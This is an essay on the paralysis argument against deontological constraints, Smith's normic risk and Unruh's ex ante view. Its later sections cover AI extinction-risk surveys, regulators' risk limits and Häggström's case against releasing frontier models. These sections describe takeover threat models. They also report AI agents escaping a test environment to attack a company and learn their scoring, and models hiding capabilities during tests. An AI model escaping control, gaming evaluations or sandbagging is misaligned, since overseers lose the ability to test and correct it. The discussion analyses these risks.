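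Gary might reply that he can't avoid affecting the future, since people will also die because he stayed at home. But the usual view is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Suppose ten people will die only if he drives, and ten others only if he stays at home. With an override level of 100, the reasons compare as follows.

| | Driving | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths | He causes them: −1,000 | He allows them: −10 |
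| Ten lives saved | He saves them: +10 | He allows them to go on: +10 |
| Total | −990 | 0 |

A defender of constraints could restore the balance by also weighting benefits that Gary causes 100 times as heavily as benefits he merely allows. Driving would then total 0 as well. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this because of a case in which a woman holds the only vial of a drug. She can use it to save one patient, or let someone else use it to save five whom she cannot reach. On the revised weights, saving the one would count for 100 and letting the five be saved would count for 5, yet she should clearly hand over the vial.

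The benefit of getting to work is far too small to make up the difference, and so are the benefits of most good deeds. If Gary drives to a beach and saves a drowning child, everything she and her descendants do will follow from his act, so the rescue will lead to further remote deaths.

Under this conclusion, a person may still move, but he should ensure, as far as he can, that he allows the consequences of his behaviour rather than bringing them about. He could be as busy as he liked in a sealed bomb shelter, but buying one in Utah, travelling there and stocking it would affect other people as much as driving to work does. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the result to a Jain ideal of sitting motionless until one starves, so as to harm no living thing.

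### Whether the driver does the harm

Most people would deny that Gary kills a pedestrian whom a stranger runs over in 2150. Warren Quinn suggested in 1989 that the constraint might not cover harms that are remote from the agent's act and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If he refuses, the dictator will buy them from a competitor and murder the same civilians. Selling still seems wrong, and the natural explanation is that the trader would be doing harm, even though other people would fire the weapons.

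This shows that another person's choice doesn't always remove the first agent's part in the harm. It doesn't show that Gary has a part in the death in 2150, because the trader knows what the dictator will do and Gary has no such knowledge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, draws the distinction in terms of causation. In a broad sense, all of a person's acts cause the identity of some future people. In the narrower sense that matters for the constraint, a woman's marriage causes her child's birth, but her old schoolteacher doesn't cause it. This is close to how people ordinarily assign blame. Anyone who relies on the distinction still needs a test for the narrower sense, and that test must count the arms trader as a cause of the harm.

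On Fiona Woollard's account of doing harm, Gary probably doesn't do the harm that eventually follows from his ordinary act. Very roughly, her account requires every fact in the chain from the agent's behaviour to the harm to be substantial, which usually means a fact about what is the case rather than what is absent. A chain that runs through two centuries of strangers' lives probably includes a fact that isn't substantial. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this would excuse too much. They imagine an illusionist who shows his audience an opaque box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. Pressing a button on top will set them going, and the person in the middle of the front row will die as a result. Whoever presses it clearly kills that person, although for all anyone knows the chain inside the box also includes a fact that isn't substantial. But this case differs from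 Gary's because the person at the button knows who will die and that pressing it will kill her. Gary doesn't know whether he will cause more deaths than he prevents.

One might instead argue that Gary also does harm by staying at home. According to Jonathan Bennett, a person makes something happen if it depends on his moving in one of a few specific ways, and allows it if most of the ways he could have moved would have led to it. Nothing else Gary might do would lead to the exact future that follows from his sitting still, so on this account he makes that future happen.

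MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a person who brings about a combination of events by sitting still may merely allow each event in it. Suppose sitting still leads to three accidents and every other option leads to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Each accident would then have happened on most of his options, even though only sitting still leads to all three. They also doubt Bennett's account. Suppose that if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but the net Henry is holding will catch five people who are falling. Quinn thought that Henry may keep still, which suggests, against Bennett, that keeping still resembles allowing a death more than killing.

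In other cases, however, staying still seems to count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws a man onto a woman's chest and he lies there until she suffocates, he seems to have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly why, so they are not fully confident that their argument implies we should sit still. If it doesn't, they expect it to imply something almost as unappealing, such as that we should follow every impulse and never make a plan.

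### Whether anyone's prospects get worse

Lenman's own answer was that a conscientious person should ordinarily disregard effects she could not have foreseen. If "unforeseeable" means having a probability below some cut-off, this is a form of discounting, and MacAskill and Mogensen object to it much as Barrington does in the case of the car wired to the world's warheads. In any case, the remote deaths Gary causes are not improbable, but he has no reason to expect more of them if he drives than if he stays at home.

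In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) explores a solution on which the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it if the act does not increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk as judged before the act. As far as Gary can tell, anyone alive in 2150 is as likely to die on the road if he drives today as if he doesn't. The ten remote deaths he causes then count as −10 instead of −1,000, both columns of the table total 0, and he may drive to work. The constraint keeps its extra weight for the pedestrians on his route, since the trip makes them slightly less safe, and against Joe's random missile.

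MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar idea, that the constraint does not forbid an act that is in everyone's interest beforehand. They argue against it by adapting a case of Frances Kamm's, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Suppose the town has 10,000 people and the ambulance would save five patients and kill one pedestrian in a typical year. Each resident's chance of dying that year would fall by 4 in 10,000. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town is still not permitted to run the ambulance, and that the constraint against killing explains why.

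Whether Unruh's view permits the ambulance depends on how we count risks. Each resident's total risk of death falls, but her risk of being killed by an ambulance rises from nothing to 1 in 10,000. If that increase alone is enough to bring back the constraint, the view forbids the ambulance. But then it also forbids Gary's trip, which creates new ways for future people to die. The view therefore solves the paralysis problem only if a person's lower risk of dying in one way can offset her higher risk of dying in another, and in that case it seems to permit the ambulance. A defender could reply that the cases still differ, because just before the ambulance hits someone it is clear whom it is about to kill, while nobody will ever be able to trace a death in 2150 to Gary's trip.

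The enchanted dice raise the same difficulty. If the person the roll saves and the person it kills are picked at random from the same crowd, nobody's risk of death increases, and the dollar seems enough to justify rolling the dice. This changes if the dice would save somebody already dying and kill somebody healthy, because the risk to healthy people then increases.

In the chapter on the paralysis problem in her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) discusses the risk of being harmed separately from the risk of doing harm. The distinction matters because Gary's trip doesn't change anyone else's prospects, but it makes him almost certain to kill somebody if remote deaths count as his doing. Like the individualist reply to Jackson and Smith, her solution therefore works best for constraints based on what potential victims can object to.

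### Working for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. So many remote deaths outweigh any ordinary benefit, but they need not outweigh a benefit to the whole of the distant future. They quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If Gary's trip causes a million remote deaths, a constraint with an override level of 100 would require a benefit worth about 100 million lives to justify it. A trip that reduced the risk of extinction by that amount would provide roughly that benefit.

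The proposed escape permits Gary to drive to a job preventing pandemics, but not to the cinema, unless the evening helps him do the job. Defenders of constraints have usually held that morality leaves people free to spend much of their lives on their own projects, and have criticised consequentialism for denying this. If they accept the escape, they have to give up that criticism. MacAskill and Mogensen don't regard this as a great loss, since they never found the criticism persuasive and are more troubled by consequentialism's failure to recognise constraints. They think anyone who wants to keep this freedom must revise the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it or failing to benefit. Unruh's view is a fairly small revision of this kind, since it gives up the extra weight against doing harm only where nobody's risk increases.

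### Improbable harms and abnormal harms

A constraint might also exclude remote deaths because of how they come about. Smith's account of risk would allow this, though he developed it for the puzzle of low-risk Russian roulette and making toast.

David McCarthy accepted in 1997 that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but held that sufficiently good reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile without asking. Smith objects that if making toast infringes a neighbour's rights and is still permissible, then a wish for toast can override a right, which makes rights very weak. McCarthy also appealed to the roulette player's intention, an argument Smith rejects with the case of the broken toaster. The reverse case also counts against this argument. If a man who doesn't like toast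 switches on his toaster only to endanger his neighbour, his motive is nasty, but it would be excessive for the neighbour to break his fingers to stop him.

Smith distinguishes two kinds of risk. The probabilistic risk of a harm depends on how likely an act is to cause it, while the normic risk depends on how abnormal it would be for the act to cause it. An outcome is abnormal if it needs a special explanation in terms of something besides the act. Rarity alone doesn't make an outcome abnormal. Any particular sequence of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but it needs no more explanation than any other.

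He makes this more precise by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. A harm's abnormality, given an act, is the number of ranks between the most normal situations in which someone performs the act and the most normal ones in which the act causes the harm. On his view, people have a right that others not expose them to harms whose abnormality is below a threshold.

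Suppose that a man's old toaster has a 1 in 600,000 chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. The man would have the same chance of killing him by playing roulette, picking at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet, and firing at him once. No probability threshold can forbid the roulette and permit the toast. In the roulette, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and the one that fires is as normal a place for it as any other. The neighbour's death would need no special explanation, so it has an abnormality of 0, and adding more revolvers wouldn't change that. For the toaster to kill him, the wiring must be faulty, the fire must spread, and the man must fail to raise the alarm. If each of these adds one rank, the death has an abnormality of 3. With an abnormality threshold of 2, the neighbour has a right against the man playing roulette on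 him but not against the man making toast.

The account also removes the gap between individuals and groups that troubled McKerlie. If it would be normal for someone in a group to suffer harm, it would be normal for some particular person in it to do so. Suppose that people downstream normally drink from the river and swallow varying amounts of the chemical, and that the highest normal amounts are harmful. Dumping the chemical there then infringes a million people's rights, whereas dumping it in the pond infringes one person's. But if a high fence keeps everyone away from the river, and the chemical is so strong that the chance of harming at least one trespasser is still 63 percent, dumping it in the river may infringe nobody's rights. Smith accepts that the landowner should then choose the river, other things being equal, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should appeal to something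 other than rights.

Normic risks also don't add up the way probabilities do. If two acts could each cause a death only through events of rank 3, and neither makes the other's danger more normal, then causing at least one death by doing both still has rank 3. A normic threshold therefore avoids the agglomeration problem, but for the same reason it doesn't account for the fact that a long enough series of safe acts will almost certainly kill somebody.

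On this account, Gary's trip may infringe nobody's rights although it will almost certainly lead to deaths, because each remote crash needs its own explanation, such as a driver's lapse of attention. The constraint still covers the cases that MacAskill and Mogensen use against other replies, since someone's death is a normal result of rolling the enchanted dice, selling weapons to a murderous dictator or pressing the button on the illusionist's box. One could object that, over several centuries, it would be far stranger for the trip to lead to no fatal crash than to lead to one. If that makes some fatal crash a normal result of the trip, it is also normal for some particular person to die in one, and the paralysis problem returns.

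Smith says little about why a right should depend on normalcy, but he suggests that an agent is not fully responsible for a harm that comes about only through independent and unusual events, whereas the roulette player is fully responsible however many revolvers there were. This fits the remote crashes well, since a careless driver in 2150 bears much more responsibility for the death than Gary does.

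### A car trip and a dangerous project

Gary's trip differs from a laboratory project to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Suppose the pathogen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and would then kill one person in a hundred. The project adds 1 in a million to each person's risk of death, which makes the expected toll 8,000 in a population of 8 billion. Gary's trip may lead to more deaths than that, but as far as anyone can tell, it is just as likely to prevent as many. The laboratory's staff can describe beforehand how their project would kill people, and it makes everyone less safe unless it also has some protective effect.

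On Unruh's view, the constraint therefore keeps its extra weight against the project. With an override level of 100, the reason against the project weighs as much as 800,000 lives, while the reason against Gary's trip, which comes only from the 1 in a million chance of hitting someone, weighs as much as a ten-thousandth of a life.

The answer is less settled on the normalcy account. If the pathogen could escape only through a torn suit, a failed filter and a missed alarm, a death from it might be as abnormal as one from the toaster, in which case the project would not infringe anyone's right against normic risk. If the laboratory used a containment method that nobody had shown to work, an escape would need no special explanation, and the project would resemble roulette. Smith notes that one could also accept a right against high probabilities of harm, but a 1 in a million risk to each person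 would fall below most thresholds. Neither right depends on how many people would die, so the case against the first laboratory's project has to rest on the 8,000 expected deaths.

The project's defenders may also claim that the research will prevent more pandemics than it causes, so that everyone's total risk falls. The laboratory would then be like the town's ambulance, and those who think the town may not run the ambulance would object to the laboratory for the same reason, even if it does lower everyone's risk.

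## How likely an AI catastrophe is said to be, and what risks regulators tolerate, 1945–2026

The case against the laboratory with the dangerous pathogen depends on two figures, the chance of an escape and the share of people who would then die. In a real case somebody has to estimate both, and a new technology has no past accidents to count. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had this problem in 1945, and AI developers have it now.

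### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, some physicists feared that an explosion could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later recalled thinking that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The project went on to explode its first bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

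Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose by radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, that any two nuclei that touched would react. Even on that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The losses fell to only about 1.6 times the gains at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far.

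They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experimental support "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses this sentence to argue that those in charge went ahead without knowing that the test was safe. But the report dates from the year after the test, so those in charge can't have read the sentence beforehand. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, remembered no such doubt. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

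The best-known probability comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Compton was recalling this fourteen years after the test, and the 1946 report contains no such figure. An energy balance doesn't produce a probability, so the figure could only be an estimate of the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so if the chance was three in a million, the expected number of deaths was about 7,000.

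### Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody has a calculation like Konopinski's for AI, so most estimates come from asking people. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers took part (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one question, the group asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

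AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. The rise in the median may overstate the change in opinion, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift can move the median from 5 to 10.

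The answers also vary widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 round gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more, some as high as 100 percent. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The highest answers pull the mean well above the median.

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered 1 percent, the mean for everyone invited would be below 3 percent, though that is an extreme assumption. The bias could also be in the other direction, since AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented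 because those companies now publish less. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that critics have underestimated how robust the survey is, partly because AI Impacts described earlier rounds too briefly.

Small changes in a survey question can affect the results more than the choice of respondents. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. If AI can do every task, it can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many of the answers were not carefully thought out. There is no reason to think the same researchers' estimates of extinction risk are more careful.

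People also misreport these figures. On a Washington State public affairs programme in November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view as a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him without correction. But the question researchers answered also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive, and it wasn't conditional on continued development.

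### Ten percent of what

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. The *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reported both statements in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, though its summary shortened Hubinger's period to "this decade". Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports no number from him.

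Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times. The two remarks are consistent if he meant the figure as an expression of concern rather than the result of a method.

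Some staff of the leading companies go further. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews and has so far published 12, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, a figure he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

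*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects older estimates from well-known figures. It lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent, Elon Musk at 10 to 30 percent, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01 percent. LeCun regards centralised control over AI, and so over the information people receive, as the biggest danger.

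These people were not all estimating the same outcome, because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other lasting disaster. Christiano's entry of 46 percent, for example, comes from a 2023 post and is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave a 20 percent probability that most humans will die in that period.

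What "10 percent" means also depends on how catastrophe is defined. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 percent chance that, without more safeguards, AI will cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event of that size should be much more likely than extinction, so the agreement between this figure and Hubinger's doesn't make either more credible.

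| Who | What might happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| MIT experts | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Within five years | 10% |
| LeCun | "Doom", loosely defined | No date | Below 0.01% |

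Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the high median partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Practised forecasters tend to be less worried than specialists. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent.

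A newspaper poll of fifty Nordic researchers in November 2026 found similar disagreement about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought the evidence was very weak. Another group declined to give an estimate because too little is known.

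### What the estimates rest on

Häggström's argument for taking the risk seriously shows how people can reach such different figures. He claims that machines could become vastly better than humans at seizing control, that this could happen fairly soon, and that unless developers align such a machine with human values, it may pursue goals that conflict with ours. For people to die out, the machine would also have to win the conflict and kill them all. Someone who gives each of these four steps a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones, gets a total of about 66 percent. Someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets 0.01 percent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate. Because the probabilities are multiplied, disagreement about each step leads to much greater disagreement about the result.

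There is evidence for some steps of the argument but not for others. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them, according to an investigation by two outside groups. This makes it harder to dismiss the claim that capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence for the last step. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that building a pathogen is like assembling Lego without instructions, because everything fails if one piece is out of place. In the same report, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that a self-improving system might not need human help, because it could make its own organisms in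 an automated laboratory. Xing's objection applies to present systems with human limitations, while Soares assumes a system far beyond them, so neither can settle the question by pointing to current biology.

Estimates also differ because people expect different things of governments. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect a ban or strict regulation. If so, their low estimates are no argument against regulating. Suppose a forecaster thinks that unrestricted development has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and that governments are 90 percent likely to prevent it. Her overall estimate is 2 percent, but the figure relevant to a company deciding whether to develop AI without restrictions is closer to 20 percent.

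Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction after it comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute checks forecasts of the steps towards it by asking for specific predictions about AI and later measuring their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Accuracy on those predictions would still be limited evidence of skill at predicting something unprecedented.

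Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, call such estimates false precision. They argue that probabilities of coin tosses come from repeated trials, whereas surveys of AI scientists only collect personal judgments. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 10 and 18 percent, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible. Evidence can support a possibility without any record of frequencies, and the physicists had no record of burning atmospheres when they had to decide whether to test the bomb.

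Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the background assumptions of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that assume consciousness. They recommend studying how companies and institutions use AI now, because any future danger would depend on it. Their criticism applies most to arguments that require machines to be conscious, whereas Häggström's requires only capability and conflicting goals. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the incidents of 2026.

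Concern remained widespread after those incidents. In a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. These answers don't give probabilities, since a researcher could call a 2 percent chance very plausible.

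### How developers rate their own models

AI companies usually describe the danger from their models in words rather than numbers. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, and that more research was needed. Häggström compares this to the caution at the end of the 1946 report.

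Later that year OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models before release. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest in any area, and the rating limited what OpenAI could do with the model. These levels mainly describe what a model can do. A high cybersecurity rating, for example, means the model could do serious damage if someone misused it or it escaped control, but doesn't indicate how likely that is.

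Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, rates the model's misalignment risk "low". That word alone doesn't specify a probability or an amount of harm. If it meant a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 80 million, and if it meant a one-in-a-million chance, the toll would be 8,000. Misalignment also covers much smaller harms, such as a model sabotaging a piece of software.

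The rating is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which also comes from Anthropic. Hubinger was predicting the effect of all AI systems over ten years, including ones nobody has built yet, while the card rates a single model. A company could truthfully describe every model it has released as low-risk and later build a more dangerous one.

Häggström doubts that the tests behind such ratings can establish even that much. A company can test a model in only a small share of the situations that will arise after release, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The company would then have to trust the model to believe the results, although the test was meant to find out whether to trust it. He thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model.

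### Official limits on imposed risk

In other industries, regulators have put numbers on the risks that companies may impose. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death for an individual is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a hazard for society's benefit. It considered a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

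The scheme resembles a combination of philosophical views. Above the upper limit, it rules out an activity except in exceptional circumstances, as an absolutist's threshold would. In the middle range, it weighs risks against costs, as a moderate constraint does. Below the lower limit, it comes close to discounting small probabilities.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal was an added risk of no more than about 1 in 2 million a year.

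To compare these figures with estimates for AI, we can assume that the AI risk is spread evenly over ten years, so a 10 percent risk over the decade is about 1 percent a year. The table also includes the 2 percent risk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept for AI development as a whole.

| Limit or estimate | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| US goal for accidents at nuclear plants | About 1 in 2 million |
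| UK broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million |
| LeCun's upper bound, over ten years | About 1 in 100,000 |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aaronson's 2 percent, over ten years | About 1 in 500 |
| Hinton's 10 percent, over ten years | About 1 in 95 |

Hinton's figure is about 105 times the British limit for the public. It is also larger than the average person's current risk of death from all causes, roughly 1 in 130 a year. Aaronson's 2 percent would exceed the British limit even if spread over a century. LeCun's bound is within the tolerable range, but a company in Britain that imposed a risk of that size would still have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

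The individual limits are also too generous for extinction risks, because they don't account for everyone dying at once. If everyone alive faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. The Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which one that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of killing 8 billion people would have to be below about 1 in 800 billion a year. Compton's three in a million would have been more than a million times that limit. However, the regulator did not draw up its criterion for extinction, and nobody could show that any activity met a standard that strict.

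In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider setting numerical limits on the risk AI companies may create. For example, a company might promise not to add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They argue that such limits are more principled than limits on what a model can do, because they directly concern harm, but are harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable records exist for AI systems that might seize control. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

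## Whether a small chance of extinction from AI triggers the full duty not to harm, 2023–2026

Häggström compares releasing a powerful AI model to a risky taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two members of your family when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of a company about to release such a model has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver. Unlike the driver, the company does not know the odds, because nobody has reliable ones for a new model. It also endangers 8 billion people instead of four, and it does not ask them first.

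The taxi case doesn't by itself support a constraint against harming, because a consequentialist would also refuse the jump, which would cause 0.04 expected deaths to save four people five minutes each. The two views imply different choices only when the benefits are large. Suppose all four people in the taxi are dying, and the only hospital that can cure them is across the bridge. Some defenders of AI development think humanity is in a similar position.

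The constraint might then apply to the release at full strength, at a strength proportional to the probability of extinction, or not at all if that probability is low enough.

### Häggström's line and Aaronson's 2 percent

Häggström denies that the duty not to harm applies in full at every probability of catastrophe. He would accept a 1 in 10^30 chance that a model ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe. A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The threshold must therefore be somewhere above 1 in 10^30, and he asks whether one in a million would be acceptable. At that probability, the expected death toll would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

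He nevertheless declines to condemn the release on this ground alone. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss reminds him of Pascal's wager, and decision theorists still disagree about when such calculations are valid. But one in a million is an ordinary risk. Gary, the commuter in Barrington's examples, takes that chance of killing someone each time he drives to work. If that chance counts against Gary under a constraint against harming, it should also count when 8 billion people are in danger.

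Häggström borrows the name for his line from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who introduced the "Faust parameter" while working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples included a quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness, and he said his own parameter might be as high as 2 percent.

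According to Häggström, Aaronson defends this figure by pointing to other threats to humanity that AI might remove. Aaronson's post mentions that hope, but he describes accepting the risk in exchange for knowledge. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrects readers who mistook the 2 percent for his estimate of the danger. He then gives an estimate, also about 2 percent, of the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He later praised Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, for seeing further ahead than he had. "The least I can do is update," he wrote in his post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book.

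A Faust parameter is the chance of catastrophe that one person would accept in exchange for the answer to a great question. A scientist may accept a 2 percent chance of dying for that answer if the catastrophe could kill only her. If it could kill everyone alive, a 2 percent chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths, mostly among people who have never wondered about quantum gravity. Constraints against harming limit what she may do to others for the sake of things she values.

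Häggström doesn't give a figure for his Faust parameter, but he says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He would put the burden of proof on the developers, which matters because the probability is so uncertain. If the evidence is compatible with both 0.01 percent and 10 percent, a constraint with a 5 percent threshold doesn't settle whether development is permissible until someone decides who has the burden of proof. Putting it on the developers resembles the principle that Isaacs discussed, under which an agent may take a moral risk only if she knows that her act is not a violation.

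Developers may be unable to meet this burden. Even if engineers could simulate an entire release, they would need about 3 million simulations without a single failure to be 95 percent confident that the chance of disaster was below one in a million. No such simulation exists, and the tests that companies do run fall far short of it. For now, the rule therefore bans releasing models of this kind. He accepts that conclusion, and anyone else who thinks that developers bear the burden and that nobody has met it must accept it too.

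### Harm that nobody intends

An absolutist who forbids only intended harm has no objection to a company releasing a model to earn money or cure diseases, even if the chance of extinction is 10 percent or 90 percent. The company does not aim at anyone's death, and its plan would go better if nobody died. To object, the absolutist needs another rule. Traditional versions of double effect add the rule that the good must be important enough to justify the harm done as a side effect, but this rule weighs benefits against harms and so is not absolute.

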